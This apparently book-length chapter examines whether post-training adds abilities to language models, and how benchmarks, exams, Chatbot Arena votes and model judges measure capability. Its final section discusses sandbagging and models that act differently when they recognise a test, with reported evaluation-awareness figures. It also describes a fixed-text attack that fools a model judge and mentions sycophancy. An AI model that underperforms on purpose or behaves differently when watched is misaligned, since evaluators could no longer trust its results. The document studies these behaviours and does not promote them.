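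Programming's share of use varies widely by product. In another study, it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, about eight times its share of all ChatGPT messages. Part of the gap arises because the Claude figure covers only work conversations, and the two products also attract different people. Technical help on ChatGPT fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and to tools that use the API. Total use grew so much that the smaller share probably still represented more than twice as many messages.

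## Did the training add abilities or make existing ones usable?

Leike's remark that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models reflects one side of a dispute about post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Leike's side holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill, and that post-training gets the model to use them on request, which researchers call elicitation. The other side holds that post-training gives a model new abilities.

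Researchers can test the two views by giving the base model good prompts and many attempts at each problem. If post-training only makes existing abilities usable, then with a good prompt the base model should do about as well as the tuned model, and with many attempts it should solve whatever the tuned model solves. If post-training adds abilities, the tuned model should solve some problems that the base model fails under any prompt and any practical number of attempts.

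The FLAN experiments provide some evidence for both answers. With examples in its prompt, the base model nearly matched the instruction-tuned model on French translation but not on natural language inference.

The number of attempts has to be practical because a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write any given answer. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it has about a 0.03% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Whether such a model "has" the ability is partly a matter of definition.

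### Evidence that pretraining supplies the ability

OpenAI made the simplest comparison with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the version trained with RLHF, though scores on individual exams differed by as much as about 12 points. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because the format makes it obvious what should come next. Essay questions would have depended more on following instructions.

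In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the elicitation view its best-known form, which they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

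Paid raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They liked LIMA's response at least as much as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, Claude's in 46% and GPT-4's in 43%. These percentages include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation although its training data contained no dialogue, and adding 30 conversations to the data greatly improved this ability.

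The test may have favored LIMA slightly. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves. They had split into two groups to keep training and test prompts apart, but they acknowledge significant contact between the groups.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token to see what tuning had changed. They had the chat version of Llama 2 respond to 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

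Most of the remaining tokens were words that conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one response, the base model's first choices included the answer, "Chihuahua", and facts about the breed's weight and length. The two models' choices also matched more often later in a response.

This measure understates what tuning does, because the base model was always continuing a response that the chat model had started. Changing a few opening tokens, such as "Here are" to "I cannot", can turn help into a refusal, even if the base model would continue either opening much as the chat model would.

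Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could supply the missing start. Before every request, they put general instructions and three example answers written in the style of a polite assistant. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the tuned versions on qualities including helpfulness and factual accuracy. We would expect this result if tuning makes existing abilities usable rather than adding new ones.

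Elicitation would also explain why damaging the training instructions did so little harm in experiments by Alajrami and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested already scored 79.9% on school mathematics before tuning, and tuning it on either normal or damaged instructions did not raise its score by even one point.

### What raters miss

The LIMA result depends on what raters liked, and raters can mistake style for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using ChatGPT responses from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal or better.

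On standard tests of exam questions, factual questions and programming, however, the models that imitated ChatGPT broadly did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was completely wrong. Workers without the expertise or time to check could easily have missed the errors.

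The experiment supports the hypothesis that a modest amount of tuning changes a model's style more than its knowledge. But it weakens LIMA's best evidence, because a preference test cannot show that a model tuned on 1,000 examples knows nearly as much as GPT-4.

Training for one narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A model fine-tuned on them improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT. It may have learned new facts or learned to give the short answers that the test rewards, but the result does not show which.

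*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". It describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. The models learned the style from a handful of examples, but their scores on mathematics and on questions that require several linked facts kept rising as a power law, so each doubling of the data brought a similar proportional gain. Tuned models also became better at using new knowledge.

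### Many attempts at the same problem

The debate has since moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Models trained this way became much better at mathematics and programming, which looked like new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models many attempts at each problem.

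Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers estimate it by making a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the correct ones, c:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

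Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved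 at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of six clear cases on the AIME. The coding results also showed a similar pattern, and programs are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

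Distillation did extend what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version solved considerably more problems, however many attempts the models were given. Imitation can therefore add ability when the examples contain reasoning that the smaller model lacks, although copying ChatGPT's conversations had not added any.

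#### Why reinforcement learning can miss hard problems

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning may get stuck. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training software scores each attempt against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

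Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

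A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model, which may lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies these rarely solved problems as the ones most at risk and proposes keeping the model close to its original behavior on them.

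### Later results on reinforcement learning

Several experiments support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when always choosing its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled attempts at each. Short training mostly taught it a useful format, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs models chose, but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

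Other experiments found problems that only the trained model could solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model on an invented family of problems that required strategies unlike those in pretraining. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained model solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither the base model nor a version trained with GRPO could solve.

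The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do. That can't fully explain the earlier results, because the mathematics models in the study by Yue and colleagues also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while the base models in the earlier study often needed more to catch up.

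Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding solutions from a stronger model. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran reinforcement learning. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the method used a stronger model's solutions, the result does not show that a model can extend its own limit by reinforcement learning alone.

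#### Tasks with several steps

Reinforcement learning may add more when a model has to act, observe the result and act again. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 search questions and gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions.

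| Model | Questions solved at least once, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 77 |
| After fine-tuning on correct search records | 73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the model gained five questions and lost one. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training, the model gained three and lost three. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never did, and the reverse happened only once.

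*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After reinforcement learning, the agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model could never do.

#### Attempts to reconcile the results

Both effects can occur in one training run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it previously couldn't solve even in 1,024 attempts. Pass@1024 then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase.

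They still call pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound", and say that early training unlocks dormant abilities. This seems hard to refute if an ability that never appeared in 1,024 attempts still counts as dormant. Their comparison of model sizes does show how much the base model matters. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME, while one with 104 billion parameters reached 72% after more steps of the same training.

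Forgetting can also hide new abilities. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models improve mainly on easy problems because they keep relying on features from pretraining. Training on hard problems can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easy ones. If the model learns to solve ten problems and forgets how to solve ten others, pass@k stays the same and the model appears to have learned nothing new.

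By late 2026, AI systems had also found proofs for open problems in mathematics. They could not have copied these proofs from their training text, so any limit that pretraining sets on their abilities extends beyond the solutions people had already written down. The proofs do not show where the ability came from, because such systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and a great many attempts.

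### What post-training takes away

Post-training can also make existing abilities harder to use. InstructGPT's scores fell on some reading and translation tests, although Anthropic's larger models mostly improved with RLHF. Later work found losses that an average test score can hide.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities became a worse guide to its accuracy. The base model was well calibrated, so RLHF weakened an ability the model already had. A likely reason is that the pretraining loss scores the probabilities a model assigns, while a reward model scores only the response.

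Yue and colleagues also note that a model's outputs typically become less random during reinforcement learning. They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes token choices more random, until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the base model's. This slightly improved the trained model's results when it was allowed many attempts, but the base model still did better, so the loss of randomness did not fully explain the gap.

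In RLHF, people's taste for familiar text may be part of the cause. In 2025, researchers proposed this explanation under the name typicality bias. The arithmetic follows from the ideal model described earlier, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose several responses are equally good, but raters slightly favor the more typical ones, so that the reward includes $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The result is

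$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

When α is twice β, the exponent is 3. If a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, training changes those probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%. The model then tells the third joke much less often, even if no rater dislikes it.

In programming, instruction tuning can improve one skill at the expense of another. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of code models on two kinds of task. In infilling, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. In completion, it writes the rest of a function from a description. These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved:

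| Parameters | Infilling, base | Infilling, tuned | Completion, base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 48.0 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| 32 billion | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |

At the largest model size, the base model alone solved 2,823 of the 17,720 infilling problems, and the tuned model alone solved 643. The tuned models were better at using a description in words and worse at fitting code into the code around it.

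Formatting may explain some of this loss. Tuned models tend to add explanations or extra code, which can break a program when the software inserts their output into a gap. The researchers tried to clean up the outputs but could not catch every case. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, fell from 64% to 11% on the same infilling test while improving at completion. A model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge of code and still get better at writing functions.

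Bansal and colleagues found a similar difference between training methods. Fine-tuning their small model on mathematics solutions lowered its scores on six tests of other abilities by an average of four to eight percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. How much making a model useful weakens its other abilities therefore depends on the training method and data.

### Which claims survive

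The assistants of 2020 to 2022 got their knowledge mostly from pretraining, as the elicitation view holds. Instruction tuning and RLHF used far less data than pretraining, and RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. But post-training taught more than style, because mathematics scores kept rising with more training examples, and FLAN improved at a type of task that examples in the prompt had not helped with.

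The case for new abilities is strongest when the training data includes solutions from a more capable model. Reinforcement learning alone has sometimes enabled models to solve problems that their base versions could not solve in hundreds of attempts, but many of the measured gains are small, and the result depends on the method, the problems and the length of training. A single experiment with a small model cannot establish the limits of larger ones.

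The distinction matters less as tasks get longer, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it could already do can finish tasks it almost never finished before. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time.

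## How did it change the way capability is measured?

If further training or a better prompt can make a model's ability usable, its test score depends on the training and the prompt as well as on the ability. This mattered less before 2020, when researchers usually built a system for one task and tested it on new questions from the same dataset. General-purpose models made it harder to set a fair test and to mark the answers.

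### Tests with an answer key

A dataset such as SQuAD comes with correct answers, so a program can do the marking. The strictest method, exact match, gives a point only if the response and the reference answer are the same. F1 gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, then

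$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the question is who painted *Guernica*, and the reference answer is "Pablo Picasso". The response "Pablo Picasso painted Guernica in Paris in 1937" is correct, but only two of its eight words are in the reference, so it scores 0.4. The wrong answer "Pablo Casals", a cellist, scores higher, at 0.5.

Such cases are rare for a system fine-tuned on SQuAD because it learns to give short answers, but an assistant tends to answer in sentences. No reference text can cover all the good responses to a request for an essay or a travel plan, and ROUGE had already done no better than chance at picking the summaries labelers preferred.

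GPT-3's few-shot prompts let researchers run one model on dozens of tests without fine-tuning it for each, but its scores then depended on the prompt. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing the details of a few-shot prompt can move a model's accuracy on the same test from 30% to 80%.

Post-training can also matter more than size. *HELMET* (2024), a test of how well models handle very long texts, includes worked examples in the prompt so that it can evaluate base models too. Even with this help, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did worse on most of the tasks than the instruction-tuned version with 8 billion.

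### One set of tests for every model

By 2022, the scores that developers published were hard to compare. Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that researchers had used 405 datasets to test more than 40 language models. They chose 16 tests as a core set and found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of them. The original papers on Google's T5 and on a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Even scores on the same dataset could be hard to compare. For example, T5 was fine-tuned for HellaSwag before being tested on it, while GPT-3 was tested by prompting.

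The HELM project put 30 models from 12 organizations through the same tests with the same prompts, each containing five worked examples. The tests cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. Besides accuracy, HELM measured properties such as calibration, toxicity and robustness, which is how well a model performs when the input contains typing errors or similar changes. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories but 38.9% when the researchers altered the text this way.

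OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning, ranked first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's tuned model ranked in the top three for each. TNLG v2, which was ten times its size, scored higher on accuracy and fairness, but Anthropic's model was more accurate than the base versions of GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM, all more than three times its size.

Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning brings a broad set of advantages. The evidence is only suggestive, because these were the only two tuned models in the study apart from some much smaller ones from OpenAI. Text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model than GPT-3, so its advantage over GPT-3 can't be attributed to tuning alone. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is a cleaner test.

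HELM used simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond to plain requests. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that more elaborate prompting would raise some scores and could lead to "qualitatively different findings". Testing every model under the same conditions made the comparison fair, but did not show the best each model could do.

### Exams written for people

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it drew attention to exams for students and for professionals such as lawyers, which had a human standard that the public already understood. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. GPT-4's rating on the programming contest website Codeforces, however, was in the bottom 5%.

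A percentile depends on who else took the exam. The legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that GPT-4's bar exam percentile was based on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the test after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed.

Exams also rely on the assumption that a person who can answer the questions can do related work that the exam doesn't test. That may not hold for a model that has read thousands of practice papers. OpenAI looked for exam questions in GPT-4's training data and reported the lower of two scores, one including the questions it found and one excluding them. This guards against memorized questions, but it cannot show whether a model that passes the bar exam can handle a client's case.

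### Rating models by votes

InstructGPT's developers had measured progress by asking paid labelers which response they preferred. Chatbot Arena opened this kind of test to anyone with a web browser. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, working as LMSYS, launched it in May 2023. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site reveals which models wrote them after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the Arena, reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

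The votes become ratings through the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns labelers' choices into a reward model's scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million of these votes, gives the version that uses the scale of chess ratings. If one model's rating is $\Delta$ points above another's, its expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

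A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. For a gap of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. If there are no ties, users prefer the lower-rated model about 36% of the time. The expected score rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400.

Chess federations update ratings after each game, and the Arena at first did the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule:

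$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the actual result and $K$ sets how far one result can move the rating. With $K$ at 32, a model rated 100 points below its opponent gains about 20 points for a win, while the favorite would gain about 12. The problem is that the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. *SciArena* instead follows the Arena's later practice and fits all the models' ratings to all the votes at once. It then repeats the calculation on 100 random resamplings of the votes to see how much the ratings vary.

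The guide's claim that the combined votes reveal "true model quality" is too strong. Workers who compared ChatGPT with its imitators often missed factual errors, and Arena voters may have no more time or expertise. Giving each model a single score also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C, but a model might be strong against one rival and weak against another.

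Ratings are also purely relative, so two excellent models could have the same gap between them as two useless ones. Arena visitors can vote that both responses are bad, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* counts that vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. The study argues that people's standards have been rising. If so, a response that would have pleased a voter in 2023 might disappoint one now, and the ratings alone would not show it.

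### Models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers also used strong models to compare responses. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who helped create the Arena, introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 and human experts agreed 85% of the time, slightly more than the 81% agreement between experts. Stanford's AlpacaEval uses a model to compare responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model.

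A model judge's agreement with people is useful only if it reflects their good reasons for preferring a response and not just their weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues found that model judges often favored whichever response came first, so they ran each comparison in both orders. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists other problems with using a single baseline: the judge may prefer text from its own model, and the ranking may change with a different baseline. The project instead has model judges vote on 2,000 past Arena battles involving 20 models, computes ratings from their votes and measures how far those ratings are from the human ratings.

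People can also exploit a model judge directly. In 2024 Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that responded to every instruction with the same fixed text, designed to confuse the judge. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, even after the correction for length described below. Because this was a deliberate attack, it is little evidence about the scores of honest entrants, but it shows that a model can achieve a high win rate without answering the question.

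#### Correcting for length and style

Both people and model judges tend to favor longer responses. In a test on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be wordy.

Their correction, published in 2024, fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the two models being compared, the instruction and the difference in length between their responses, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the Arena's.

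The Arena made a similar change in August 2024. Its style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot s\big)$$

The ratings are now $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, $s$ is the difference in style between the two responses, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. In practice, length, headings, lists and bold type have separate terms, and length had by far the largest effect. For example, if $\gamma$ were 0.25, a model with a style advantage of 1 would win 56% of votes against an equally rated rival. Without the correction, that advantage would add about 43 points to its rating.

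Style control removes the statistical association between winning and a response's length and formatting. This is slightly different from removing the bias from length and formatting, which is what *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says it does. Some long responses win because they contain more useful information, and the correction also removes some of the credit for that information. It doesn't adjust for other kinds of appeal, such as a flattering tone.

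### The Leaderboard Illusion

As the Arena's rankings became important for publicity, developers had more reason to tailor models to them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place but was not the version it had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the rankings, where it placed 32nd.

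*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. Its researchers had become suspicious when they noticed that their own open model, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than commercial models. According to a passage quoted by Willison, they asked the operators about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a handful of companies could test many variants before a release and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the launch of Llama 4. Publishing only the best result would raise the score even if all the variants were equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the standard error of a rating at roughly 400 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 9 points after 2,000 votes. With that error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally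 good variants would score about 18 points above its true rating on average.

The study also criticized how the Arena shared its data. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the votes and prompts, while 83 open models together had received 29.7%. To measure how much this data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test whose prompts come from the Arena and closely resemble the training data.

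Removing models can also distort the rankings, because the ratings depend on a network of comparisons. According to The Decoder, the study found that 205 of 243 models had stopped appearing in battles without explanation, while the operators officially listed only 47 as retired.

The operators rejected the findings. They said the rankings reflected real preferences, and that if private testing helped companies optimize for what millions of people like, "that's a positive thing". LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the bias from choosing the best variant disappears quickly because the model keeps receiving new votes after its release. The operators still promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every company may test several variants.

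They are right about luck, since new votes will pull down the rating of a variant that won by chance. But variants also differ in how well they suit the Arena's voters, and new votes will confirm that kind of advantage. The rating accurately measures what visitors to the site like, but as a measure of capability it has the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

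The site is now called Arena, and its rules are stricter. Under its policy updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), a company that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, then release it within two weeks. Otherwise Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. This deals with the Llama 4 problem, but a company could still test several variants and release the most popular one.

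### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. A low score therefore shows the least that the model can do, provided the model didn't see the answers in training. It may be able to do more under other conditions.

Evaluators try to close this gap by eliciting as much ability as they can. They rewrite prompts, add worked examples, allow more time to reason, provide tools, take the best of many attempts or fine-tune the model on the task. Each method that fails makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning is the most powerful of these methods, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it may teach the ability as well as reveal it.

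ARC-AGI-3 shows how much test conditions can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few moves as possible. People can solve all the games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 the best at 0.5%.

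In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The result surprised the company because the model had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again and again. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarize older material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

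ARC Prize replied that its scores came from the same setup for every company, without special settings, so that people could compare them. It has since started to publish both kinds of result. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the developer's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves. These are scores, in percent, from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

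| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to reach 100%. Anyone who saw only its standard score would have concluded that it could not solve nearly a third of the test. The setup also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard column but is behind both OpenAI models in the other.

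GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the standard setup largely tested how well the model kept notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup, so the model could solve nearly everything even at the lowest effort level once it retained its own reasoning. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

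Each score is useful for a different purpose. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the minimal setup, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The adapted score is a better guide to what the model can do for paying customers, because they can turn on the same features. Mixing the two causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, although ARC Prize had published both figures on the same day and said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

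Giving a model tools can also change what a test measures. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. The roughly 500 people who had set the human standard had no such tools, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Models that recognize tests

Elicitation assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that detects it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it usually does. Either would make the test a poor guide to how the model performs in ordinary use.

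Models now often recognize tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only consider it. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier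 Claude models.

Even this does not show how the choices changed. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If a model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its awareness does not distort the results. To find out, evaluators would have to compare its behavior when it suspects a test with its behavior when it does not, which gets harder as fewer of their tests seem like real use to the model.

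These figures weaken the assumption that a model with a low score on a dangerous skill lacks that skill. But they come from tests of behavior, where a model has an obvious reason to look good, so they are not evidence that models hide their abilities on mathematics or programming tests.

### Did the forecasts for question answering come true?

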